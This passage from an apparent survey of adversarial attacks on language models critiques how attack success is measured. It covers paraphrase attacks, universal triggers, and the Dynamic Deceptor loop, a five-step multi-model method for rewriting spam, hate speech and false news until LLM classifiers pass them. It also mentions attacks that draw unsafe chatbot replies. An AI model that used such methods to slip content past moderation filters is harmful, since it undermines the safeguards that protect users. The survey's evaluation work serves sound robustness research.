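| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
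| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

Model size alone gives little protection against paraphrasing. Qwen2.5-32B has ten times as many parameters as the 3B version but is only slightly more robust on SimpleQuestions and no more robust on TruthfulQA. The DeepSeek models, which are far larger, have similar error rates with one paraphrase but much lower rates with five, so their errors must be concentrated on fewer questions.

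GPT-5, the strongest model attacked in any of the experiments with reworded questions and texts described here, does far better than the rest. None of these experiments tests the strongest models of late 2026, and Sharma and colleagues leave larger reasoning models as an open question.

The training helped, but less than these figures suggest, because ordinary paraphrases also caused many errors. The next table compares paraphrasers used against Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA.

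| Paraphraser | One paraphrase | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 30.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after the first stage | 38.7% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after both stages (Hallucination-R1) | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 41.8% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 50.8% | 84.5% |

Training raised the small model's rate by 15 points for single paraphrases, but untrained DeepSeek-V3 did better than the trained model and was almost level with it on the worst of five paraphrases. Part of the reason may be that the prompt suggests double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language to every paraphraser. Most people ask questions very differently. Some of the victims' original answers may also have been lucky guesses, since Qwen2.5-7B got only 41% of the TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording.

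Why particular paraphrases cause errors is unclear. Harmful and harmless ones overlapped heavily in length and grammatical complexity.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrased SimpleQuestions with the correct answers, then tested it on up to eight paraphrases of each new question. The share of questions for which it answered every paraphrase correctly rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, and from 5.7% to 18.3% when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the test paraphrases. The share for which it answered at least one correctly fell slightly, which suggests that the model became more consistent without learning many new facts. Yu and colleagues do not compare this with fine-tuning on the original questions alone, so it's hard to tell how much the paraphrasing contributed.

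### How often people agree with the judge

A model that judges equivalence can make mistakes, and each change of meaning that it accepts can inflate the success rate.

Sharma and colleagues had two people assess 150 random examples with the judge's own criteria. They report agreement as Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The judge's κ was 0.680 with one annotator and 0.639 with the other. The two people agreed with each other at 0.634, so the judge did about as well as a person. But this also means that people often disagree about whether two questions are equivalent. Of the paraphrases that the judge accepted, the two annotators appear to have rejected 18.5% and 10.7%.

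For Hallucination-R1, at least three graduate students judged each of 500 random pairs from TruthfulQA, and the majority verdict counted. They accepted 83% of single paraphrases, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% and two other language models accepted 83.7% and 85.8%. These rates are close, but people and models may not have accepted the same paraphrases. The 4.5-point gap between people and DeepSeek-V3 is small compared with the error rates of most victim models, but not compared with GPT-5's 6.2%.

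Both checks used random paraphrases, which probably makes the judges look more reliable than they are for successful attacks. Suppose a judge accepts 100 paraphrases, ten of which have changed the meaning. The victim model answers nine of the 90 faithful paraphrases incorrectly. It also departs from the listed answer on nine of the other ten, because the question has changed. Half of the attack's 18 apparent successes are therefore invalid, even though the judge was right about 90% of the paraphrases it accepted. A search makes this worse because it continues until it finds an apparent success. Iyyer and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by having people label only successful attacks.

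Model judges are nevertheless much stricter than the embedding similarity that many older attacks rely on. Sharma and colleagues also ran a white-box attack that replaced individual words and used embedding similarity to limit the change. With similarity thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95, the model judge rejected 85–100% of the apparent successes. Even at 0.99, it rejected 60% for one victim model and 67% for another.

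Lunardi and colleagues leave manual checks of their paraphrases to future work, and Choi reports none.

### Rewriting messages to get past a filter

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used several cooperating models to rewrite spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news so that a classifier would accept them. The classifiers were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, each given a prompt that described the task. The attacker saw only the classifier's label.

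Their main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, repeats five steps for up to eight rounds:

1. One model explains why the classifier might have flagged the text.
2. A second turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite.
3. A third rewrites the text.
4. A fourth scores the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10, and it needs at least 6 or 7 to pass.
5. If the classifier still flags the text or the similarity is too low, the result goes back to the first two models.

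All four roles can use the same model with different prompts. A cheaper version, Static Deceptor, omits the first two roles, so the rewriting model decides what to change. With GPT-4o, it cost $0.015 per text, compared with $0.070 for the dynamic version.

| Task | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | Llama-3-70B, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
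| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

The highest success rates are the least convincing, because some rewrites may have removed the hateful or false content that the classifier was meant to detect. In one example, a tweet rates a woman on a scale of 1 to 10 and calls her a "bitch". The rewrite, produced under instructions to avoid offensive language, calls her "this person", so a classifier that no longer flags the tweet as hateful may well be right. In another, a false claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee becomes a claim that he "supported" it, which is a different statement and might be true. Sultana and colleagues found such neutralising effects when they inspected the rewrites, but did not estimate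 how common they were.

The spam results are better evidence of a real weakness, since a scam message remains a scam when it is reworded politely. One rewritten message tells the recipient about changes to a monthly bill and asks them to call a given number. But many rewrites replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. A spammer would have to put the real links and numbers back, and the classifier might then flag the message again.

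Static Deceptor's success with spam on Llama-3-70B is also partly due to poor judging. Llama gave high similarity scores to many rewrites that kept only fragments of the original message. Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as the judge instead. With GPT-4o in all the attacking roles and Llama as the victim, Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 53.1% of the text messages and 47.8% of the other spam.

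### Lowering one model's score and sparing the others

*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* examines whether someone could reword a benchmark so that one model does worse while its rivals do as well as before. A company could use such a rewording to make a competitor look bad on a test that appears fair.

The attack rewords 285 MMLU questions, favouring paraphrases that the target, Qwen2.5-7B, gets wrong but that don't change the answers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing among ordinary paraphrases was not very selective, lowering accuracy by 6 points for the target, 4 for Mistral and 5 for Llama. The researchers then trained the paraphraser on pairs of its own outputs, one that had worked well and one that had worked badly. After two rounds of training, the target had lost 9 points, Mistral 1 and Llama 4. A third round took the target's loss to 10 points, or about 28 questions.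 The accompanying text says that the other models changed by no more than 2 points, which doesn't match the figure for Llama.

This lowered the target's score from 81% to 71% but did not change the ranking, as the target stayed well ahead of Llama, at about 60%, and Mistral, at about 51%. Replacing words using the models' probabilities had more effect on a different set of models. It lowered Qwen2-7B's score from 74% to 52% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 69% to 60%, which reversed their order. No one checked whether people would still give the same answers to the altered questions.

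The researchers also tried to raise the target model's score. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81% to 86%, but only when the paraphraser put almost no weight on protecting the other models' scores, and Llama's score fell by 16 points.

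## Why an attack built for one task seldom fits another

A change that preserves the correct answer in one task can alter it in another. "The chef prepares wonderful food" is still a favourable review when "cooks" replaces "prepares". But "A man is slicing bread" entails "A man is preparing food" and does not entail "A man is cooking food", so in inference the same replacement changes the correct label from entailment to neutral. Someone who applies a synonym attack built for reviews to inference without adapting it would therefore count some correct answers as errors.

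Under Jia and Liang's general definition of an adversary, the correct answer can change along with the paragraph and the question, as long as the attacker knows the new answer. Finding the new answer usually takes human work, so most attackers try to keep the old one. According to Li and colleagues, such attacks assume that the altered text keeps both its meaning and its label. Text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its label, but the label can also stay the same when the meaning changes, as when Ribeiro and colleagues' rule replaces "is" with "was" in a review.

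### What each task allows

| Task | Added text | Edited letters or words | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive question answering | Facts about something else are fair. A rival answer to the question is not. | Misspellings and synonyms are fair outside the answer. A new name or date in the question is not. | The question may change if it still asks for the same thing. Rewording the passage can delete the answer. |
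| Sentiment | Neutral facts are fair. A new opinion may not be. | Meaning may shift a little if the verdict stays the same. Reversing a word of praise is not fair. | A full rewrite is fair if every opinion keeps its strength. Softening one can change the verdict. |
| Inference | Compatible facts may join the premise if the hypothesis already follows. An unsupported detail in an entailed hypothesis is not fair. | Misspellings are fair. A broader word usually keeps entailment, and a narrower one often breaks it. | Either sentence may change if no detail appears or disappears. |
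| Translation | Anything may be added, but the old reference translation no longer fits. | Misspellings that a reader can undo are fair. A word with another meaning needs another translation. | Rewording is fair, but a score that matches words may fall without any error. |

In extractive question answering, even a perfect paraphrase can be invalid. Suppose the passage is "The Halden bridge opened on 30 June 1931" and the question is "When did the Halden bridge open?" Adding "The Torvik tunnel opened on 4 May 1950" or changing the question to "On what date did the Halden bridge open?" leaves the answer intact. But if the attacker rephrases the passage as "The Halden bridge opened on the last day of June 1931", the system can no longer return "30 June 1931". Its best available answer, "the last day of June 1931", would get about half credit.

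In sentiment classification, adding an opinion to a review can change its correct label. "The plot is thin, but I laughed all the way through" is a positive review, and it stays positive if the attack adds "The cinema seats 300 people". If the attack adds "By the end I wanted my money back", a reader might well call the review negative. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, put phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of positive film reviews and counted negative classifications as errors. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 91% to as little as 4%, but many of those negative classifications may have been reasonable.

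In natural language inference, the effect of an addition depends on which sentence the attacker adds it to. The premise "A man is slicing bread in a kitchen" entails the hypothesis "A man is preparing food". Adding "for his children" to the hypothesis undoes the entailment, because the premise mentions no children. Adding "A dog is asleep under the table" to the premise leaves the entailment intact. But if the hypothesis were "There is an animal in the kitchen", the same addition would change the correct label from neutral to entailment.

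### When the right output changes with the input

Attacks on translation usually compare the system's output with a human translation of the original sentence. If the attacker changes "The museum closes at six" to "The museum opens at six", a perfect system will translate the new sentence correctly and score worse against the original's translation. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, point out that under such scoring, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" would count as an attack. They propose that an adversarial example should keep the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the output.

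To measure this, let x be the source sentence and x′ the altered version, and let y be the human translation. The system translates x as m and x′ as m′. With similarity scores s between 0 and 1, the loss in translation quality is

d = [s(y, m) − s(y, m′)] / s(y, m), or 0 if quality did not fall,

and the attack's success is

S = s(x, x′) + d.

An attack succeeds if S > 1, or equivalently if d > 1 − s(x, x′). This means the translation lost a larger share of its quality than the source lost of its meaning. Dividing by s(y, m) makes results comparable between languages that are easy and hard to translate.

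Suppose that two changes to the museum sentence do equal damage to the score. The figures are invented.

| Altered sentence | Source similarity | Translation score | d | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The musuem closes at six" | 0.95 | 0.60 → 0.36 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| "The museum opens at six" | 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Only the misspelling counts as a success, but that result depends on the similarity score. Michel and colleagues recommend human ratings or, when those are unavailable, chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU. But chrF would score a change from "opens" to "closes" as small, because the two sentences share most of their letters.

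Michel and colleagues then attacked translation systems by replacing three words per sentence. They used gradients to choose the words, so these are white-box attacks, but the criterion applies to any attack. The table gives the results for a word-level LSTM that translates French into English.

| Permitted replacement | Source similarity | d | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
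| One of the ten nearest words in the embeddings | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

Across three languages and several systems, only letter swaps had an average S consistently above 1. Replacing words with their neighbours, the basis of TextFooler's success on reviews, did not. The test was not quite fair to synonym attacks, because the neighbours came from ordinary embeddings and could be poor, as when "interrogate" replaced the French word for "why". chrF also probably favours letter swaps. METEOR, which recognises synonyms, scored the neighbouring words as closer to the original than the letter swaps in Czech and German, though not in French.

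Training on invalid examples also harms the model. When the LSTM trained only on sentences with arbitrary replacements, its chrF score on ordinary French text fell from 55.7 to 53.4, compared with 55.6 when it trained on letter swaps. Michel and colleagues attribute the fall to altered sentences whose original translations were no longer acceptable.

Even this criterion needs changes to fit a classifier. A label is either right or wrong, so d can only be 0 or 1, and any changed label would give S > 1 if the source kept any of its meaning. Michel and colleagues say the threshold would have to be different for classification.

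### Replies that should change and replies that should not

In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested dialogue systems for oversensitivity and overstability. Their "Should-Not-Change" edits keep the meaning of a message, so a suitable reply stays suitable. The "Should-Change" edits alter the meaning, for example by turning "You need to install Ubuntu" into "You need to uninstall Ubuntu".

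The main test used chat logs in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. Niu and Bansal compared each of the system's replies with the one a person had given to the original message, using separate F1 scores for technical verbs and technical nouns. They also measured how similar the system's replies were before and after the edit. The table gives results for VHRED, a recurrent network.

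| Edit | Should the reply change? | Verb F1 | Noun F1 | Similarity of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.94 | 3.52 | – |
| Swap neighbouring words | No | 6.10 | 3.42 | 0.71 |
| Drop common words | No | 5.49 | 3.44 | 0.50 |
| Replace words with paraphrases | No | 5.38 | 3.18 | 0.58 |
| Reword with a neural network | No | 4.25 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Add grammatical errors | No | 5.60 | 3.09 | 0.58 |
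| Add a negation | Yes | 6.06 | 3.42 | 0.69 |
| Use an opposite | Yes | 5.85 | 3.56 | 0.66 |

A lower F1 score is a bad sign for the first five edits but a good one for the last two. VHRED was oversensitive to every harmless edit except swapped words, and neither negations nor opposites lowered its scores significantly. The similarity figures, unlike the F1 scores, show that VHRED's replies did change after a negation, but only about as much as when neighbouring words were swapped. All the F1 scores are very low, so they are weak evidence about whether any single reply was right.

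The two kinds of edit also need different defences. For harmless edits, Niu and Bansal trained the system to give the original reply to the altered message. A negation makes the original reply wrong, so they trained the system to make that reply less probable after the altered message than after the original. This lowered the verb score under negation from 6.06 to 5.01, where lower is better.

Niu and Bansal then turned to a second task, CoCoA, where none of the edits that had worked on the Ubuntu logs was effective. In CoCoA, two programs each hold a private list and exchange messages to find the one entry that both lists contain. They succeeded 94% of the time with normal messages and 82% of the time when random words replaced every message. When the random messages kept the names of people, schools and so on, the rate was 95%. The attack failed because the programs mostly ignored the wording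 and relied on each other's visible guesses, not because the examples were invalid.

### Other parts that belong to one task

Some components of an attack work only on the task they were built for. AddSent's 26 types of fake answer and roughly 50 grammar rules require a question with a short phrase as its answer, and AddAny's search requires an F1 score to minimise. CatAttack's judge needs a problem with one checkable answer, and its added question about whether the answer is around 175 would be irrelevant to a film review. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers judge an attack by the task's performance measure, so the way damage is measured also changes with the task.

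Many attacks also exploit a habit that models learn from a particular kind of training data, as AddSent does with systems that match words from the question. Li and colleagues collect other examples:

- Inference models associate "no" and "never" with contradiction, because the people who wrote the training examples often made contradictions by negating the premise.
- Translation systems tend to give an ambiguous word its most frequent sense.
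- Summarisers can learn to favour the start of an article. In one set of *New York Times* articles, 88.6% of the reference summaries come from the first half.

A sentence in AddSent's style would have no obvious effect on a summariser, whereas moving an article's main point to the end might.

### What carries over

The search for important words is the easiest part of an attack to reuse on another task, because it needs only a number that changes when the attack is working. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a study of how to detect word-level attacks, runs TextFooler and three other attacks within TextAttack. *SEEM* (2025) applies the same search to software that chooses tools for an AI system by reading their descriptions. It ranks the words in a description by how much they affect the choice.

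In RL-ATTACK, Chen and colleagues use the same attacker, training method and search for inference and for attempts to get unsafe replies from chatbots, changing only the reward and the definition of success. A chatbot attack succeeds if a separate safety judge classifies the reply as unsafe. Training improved the attacker in all six chatbot settings they tested.

But after finding an influential word, an attacker must still work out which replacements the task allows, as TextFooler's trouble with inference showed. An attacker can ask a language model to reword almost any text, but must check the result in a way that suits the task, as the rewritten spam and hate speech showed.

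### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for universal triggers, single phrases that mislead a model on almost any input. They sought the phrase t that minimises

average over inputs x of L(ỹ, f(t + x)),

where ỹ is the wrong answer they want and L is the loss, which is low when the model f favours that answer. The search starts with a phrase such as "the the the" and adds it to a batch of inputs. It uses gradients to estimate which replacement for each word would lower the loss most, makes the best replacements, and repeats with new batches. This requires the model's weights, but anyone can then use the finished trigger on another model without queries.

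Wallace and colleagues call the loss "the only task-specific component" of the search, and they used the method on several tasks.

| Task | Trigger | Effect on a model used in the search | Effect on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | "zoning tapping fiennes" | Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1% | – |
| Inference | "nobody", before the hypothesis | Accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 89.5% to 0.03% | From 90.9% to 0.5% |
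| "Where" questions in SQuAD | A string containing "new york" | It answered "new york" 46.7% of the time | 5.9–9.4% of the time |

In practice, both the loss and the choice of allowed words depended on the task. For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues barred words that express an opinion, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would not be a fair test. Arockiaraj and colleagues ran the same kind of search without this ban, and it returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 9%. Much of the extra drop in accuracy may come from allowing opinion words.

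Wallace and colleagues mention no such ban for inference, though one may have been just as necessary there. "Nobody a man is preparing food" is ungrammatical, but a reader could take it as a denial, which would make contradiction the right label. "Championship" lowered accuracy almost as much and is harder to read as a denial, so the models' weakness is probably real.

The inference triggers are closely tied to the training data. The trigger "nobody", for example, is the word most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI. Triggers lowered accuracy on contradictory pairs by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot increase that overlap for every pair.

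### Do triggers cross tasks?

These triggers work across the inputs of one task, and Wallace and colleagues left the search for triggers that work across tasks to future research. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), triggers found on one set of film reviews lowered accuracy on another by 18–34%, but both sets are used for sentiment classification. *MINIMAL* (2021) applies one method to sentiment, inference and paraphrase detection, which shows that the method works across tasks but not that a single trigger does.

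Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) give better evidence in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*. They used RoBERTa's weights and ordinary Wikipedia text to search for triggers before the model was trained for a particular task. The triggers made it worse at guessing a missing word. Many look like stray text from web pages, such as "Videos Loading Replay".

Xu and colleagues then tried the triggers on versions of RoBERTa trained to detect fake reviews, fake news and hate speech and to classify sentiment and news topics. These versions classified each text by filling a gap placed before it, as in "It was ___". With three attempts per input, the best set of triggers changed an average of 49.9% of correct answers across six datasets, compared with about 18% for random words of the same length. Conventionally trained classifiers, which have a separate output for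 labels instead of a gap to fill, were not vulnerable to the triggers.

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested transfer between tasks with black-box access. The victim was Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a text by returning a probability for each permitted answer. One copy of Jev can perform many tasks, because the question defines the task. Common attacks on chatbots, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 tests.

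An adaptive search did much better. It started from a short phrase and repeatedly made 64 variants by changing, adding or removing words. It kept the 16 best phrases so far, ranked by the model's average probability of "no" on ten texts whose right answer was "yes". To keep the right answer fixed, Liu and colleagues banned words that name the subject of the question, such as "sport" or "team" for a question about sports news. They allowed up to 5,000 candidates, or about 50,000 queries. The resulting phrases changed the answer for 43% of new texts from the same dataset, while a neutral note changed none.

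They then tried each of nine phrases on the other eight datasets, which asked different questions. The average success rate over these 72 combinations of phrase and dataset was 18%. The rate was at least 50% in 11 of them and below 20% in 51. The most successful phrase was built for a question about whether research papers are about computer science. It changed 90–100% of answers on five other datasets, including ones that asked about sports news and chemical patents. It accounts for more than a third of all successes, and the other eight phrases average roughly 12%.

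A trigger can work across tasks, but most of these transferred poorly. The successful cases covered various subjects, but every question had a yes-or-no form, and every attack pushed a correct "yes" towards "no". Eight of the nine phrases contain "no" or "false", and Liu and colleagues found that each type of answer had its own trigger. Like the stray web text that misled RoBERTa, these phrases seem to interfere with how the model gives its answer, whatever the text is about. Neither study tested whether one trigger could also disrupt a task with a different kind of output, such as translation or extractive question answering.

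## How success rates are counted and compared

Researchers report the damage from an attack in at least four ways, and the choice of measure can change which model looks most vulnerable. The 18% average for FlipJev's phrases on other datasets is the share of answers changed, while the 29.1% for the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is the accuracy that remained, so a stronger attack raises the first figure and lowers the second.

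### Four measures of the same damage

Suppose that a test has N inputs. The victim answers C of them correctly before the attack, and the attack makes it err on S of those C. Most attacks skip the inputs that the victim already gets wrong. Then

- after-attack accuracy = (C − S) / N
- attack success rate = S / C
- absolute loss = S / N
- relative rise in error = (N − C + S) / (N − C)

The fourth measure is the error rate after the attack divided by the error rate before it, so a value of 3 means that errors tripled. The next table applies all four measures to invented results for four victim models on the same 1,000 inputs. Bold marks the model that looks worst on each measure.

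| Victim | Correct before | Made to err | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Absolute loss | Relative rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 980 | 98 | 88.2% | 10% | 9.8 points | **5.9** |
| X | 900 | 360 | 54% | 40% | **36 points** | 4.6 |
| Y | 600 | 300 | 30% | **50%** | 30 points | 1.8 |
| Z | 300 | 60 | **24%** | 20% | 6 points | 1.1 |

A different victim does worst on each measure. Z has the lowest after-attack accuracy mainly because its accuracy was already low before the attack, and W's errors grew by the largest factor because it started with only 20. Someone choosing a model for a spam filter should probably look at after-attack accuracy, since that is the performance they would get. The success rate is more useful for judging the attack.

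All four measures rank attacks in the same order when the attacks are tested against the same victim model on the same inputs, because N and C are then fixed and each measure depends only on S.

Researchers sometimes alter every input, as in random rewording, including inputs the model already gets wrong. If S right answers become wrong and G wrong answers become right, the absolute loss in accuracy is (S − G) / N, where N is the total number of inputs. The success rate is still S / C, where C is the number of inputs the model got right before the change.

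The code that Collinear AI released for CatAttack uses the name "attack success rate" for the relative rise in error, so CatAttack's 3.0 and TextFooler's 90% share a label but measure different things. Rajeev and colleagues also describe the rise in R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5% as an increase of more than 300%, although tripling is an increase of 200%. If the "700 percent" that Weights & Biases reports for later experiments was calculated the same way, it means seven times as many errors rather than eight.

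### A success rate of 100% from seven inputs

The success rate counts only inputs that the victim model got right before the attack, and there may be very few of them. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that BERT-Attack succeeded against BERT 100% of the time, but on only seven inputs. The test apparently contained 20 texts, and BERT got the other 13 wrong without any attack.

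The same study reports a success rate of 0% against RoBERTa, again from seven inputs, and describes this as complete resilience. With so few inputs, an attack that works 65% of the time would succeed on all seven in about one experiment in 20 (0.65⁷ is 4.9%), and one that works 35% of the time would fail on all seven equally often. The results therefore suggest a difference between the two models but give little information about its size. This difference is also hard to attribute to the models, because the study's plan was to test BERT on sentiment and RoBERTa on question answering.

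A larger run with TextFooler gives a more reliable success rate of 93.75% (45 of 48 attempts). But BERT had classified only 48 of 100 texts correctly before the attack, about what guessing between two labels would achieve. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, BERT classified 86% of short film reviews correctly before the attack. Success against a classifier that is close to guessing is weak evidence that the attack would work against an accurate one.

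Gidatkar and colleagues also define the success rate in two ways, as a share of all test inputs and as a share of only those the victim got right before the attack. The first is the absolute loss in accuracy, and under it the 100% becomes 35% and the 93.75% becomes 45%.

A large test can also provide less information than its size suggests. GSM-Symbolic, a test from Apple researchers, turns each of 100 templates into many school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. A model that fails on one version of a template may fail on all of them, so 1,000 problems from 100 templates provide less information than 1,000 unrelated problems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) therefore estimates its margins of error by resampling whole templates. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluates 20 open-weight models with a statistical method that includes a separate effect for each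 question, and finds that the reported drops in score on GSM-Symbolic are often statistically weak.

### Three tries against one

As with the human scores under AddSent, several tries at each input produce more errors than one, even if the changes do no harm at all. If the victim errs with probability e on each independent try, the chance of at least one error in k tries is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

With e = 1.5% and k = 3, this is 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%.

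CatAttack counted an error on a problem if any of three added sentences led to one. By this measure, R1 erred on 4.5% of problems, against a baseline of 1.5%. The smaller distilled model erred on 8.0%, which was 2.83 times its baseline, so its baseline was about 2.8%. If these baselines are error rates for a single run, three independent tries at the same rates would give about 4.4% for R1 and 8.2% for the distilled model. Three sentences that had no effect could therefore have produced nearly the same results.

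Rajeev and colleagues describe their baselines as random success rates "calculated over 10 runs per query", but it is unclear what this means. It could mean the average error rate over ten runs, in which case the comparison favours the attack. It could also mean the share of problems the model got wrong at least once in ten runs, which would favour the baseline. An average seems more likely, because they averaged their other results over runs. They do not mention giving the model three tries at each unaltered problem to match the three attack sentences.

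The formula gives only an upper limit, because errors tend to fall on the same hard problems. A model that always fails the same 15 problems in 1,000 has an error rate of 1.5% after one try and after a hundred. With one of Yu and colleagues' paraphrases, DeepSeek-V3 erred on 40% of simple factual questions. If errors were independent, the rate for the worst of five paraphrases would have been 92%, but the measured rate was 51%. If 1.5% is R1's average, a fair baseline for three tries is between 1.5% and 4.4%, and the combined effect of the sentences is between almost nothing and a tripling of the error rate.

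The figures for single sentences are better evidence, since each sentence gets only one try. On average, the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by about 1.6 and the distilled model's by about 1.5. This suggests a real but modest effect, though the evidence rests on few errors. On 225 problems, a rise from 1.5% to 3% means going from about three errors per run to about seven.

Repeating the runs is of limited help because each run uses the same problems. Collinear AI's code defaults to six runs at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, so at zero all six runs will often give the same answer. A better test would sample three answers to each unaltered problem, count the problem as failed if any answer is wrong, and compare the resulting failure rate with the combined rate for the three sentences.

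### When the error is not an error

All four measures depend on S, which is too high if some of the altered texts no longer deserve their original label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore count an example as successful only if it fools the victim and meets the validity constraints that suit the attacker's situation. These can cover its meaning, its grammar, its overlap with the original, and whether a reader would suspect tampering.

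Human judges rated whether the changes made by TextFooler and by Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack preserved the meaning of the original text. On a scale where 4 means "agree" and 5 means "strongly agree", TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. In one successful TextFooler attack, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

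These ratings don't necessarily contradict Jin and colleagues, whose judges gave 92% of TextFooler's altered film reviews their original label, because Jin and colleagues asked about the label, not the meaning. An example can fail Morris and colleagues' test and still be valid for sentiment classification, although the "motorbike" review fails on both meaning and label.

Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler's search with stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between each word and its replacement to 0.9, and between the whole texts to 0.98, after asking people which thresholds preserved the meaning. They also added the grammar checker. The victim model was BERT throughout.

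| Test | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. An automatic threshold rejects some good synonyms along with the bad ones, so more than 5–15% of attacks may be able to produce a valid example. Most of the fall came from the limit on individual words. With only the other two constraints in place, the success rate was 53–87%.

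When Morris and colleagues ran the search methods from TextFooler and the genetic attack under the same limits on 1,000 short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded more often. This reversed the ranking suggested by the original papers, in which Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack.

| Limits | Search | Success | Average queries |
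|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Strict | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search found slightly more examples under both sets of limits, so TextFooler's published advantage came from looser limits. But the genetic search needed at least 40 times as many queries, so TextFooler's search is still the better choice for an attacker limited to 100 queries per text.

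### Comparing quality at equal damage

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) adjusted six attacks so that each left a sentiment classifier with roughly the same accuracy, then compared the quality of the texts. Morris and colleagues instead compared success under fixed limits. Attacks that lower accuracy more usually also degrade the text more, so comparing each attack at its own maximum would mix the two effects.

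The table shows how people judged the sentiment of short Yelp reviews after three of the six attacks had lowered a recurrent network's accuracy from 97% to about 75%. TextFooler was the only black-box attack of the six. HotFlip and TYC are white-box attacks that replace words. Each row for an attack covers 50 of its successes.

| Text | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
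| Unaltered | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that these methods in a way "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the original. That fairly describes about a fifth of TextFooler's successes here. Some of the disagreement is ordinary human variation, because people also labeled about 14% of the unaltered reviews differently than expected.

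TextFooler did best on these criteria, but of the three attacks, its examples were the least likely to fool BERT as well. Xu and colleagues found that they tended to lie only just across the original classifier's decision boundary. A ranking based on the original classifier can therefore be wrong for an attacker who plans to use the examples against another model.

### What human filtering removes

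For the Adversarial GLUE benchmark, Wang and colleagues report a curated success rate alongside the ordinary one:

curated success rate = V / C,

where V is the number of successes that survive both the automatic filters and the human check. The next table gives both rates for three attacks, averaged over versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The last column is Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's κ for several annotators, before the final filtering.

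| Task | Attack | Ordinary success rate | Curated success rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | TextFooler | 95.4% | 9.0% | 0.20 |
| | BERT-Attack | 39.8% | 4.0% | 0.24 |
| | TextBugger | 88.1% | 8.9% | 0.50 |
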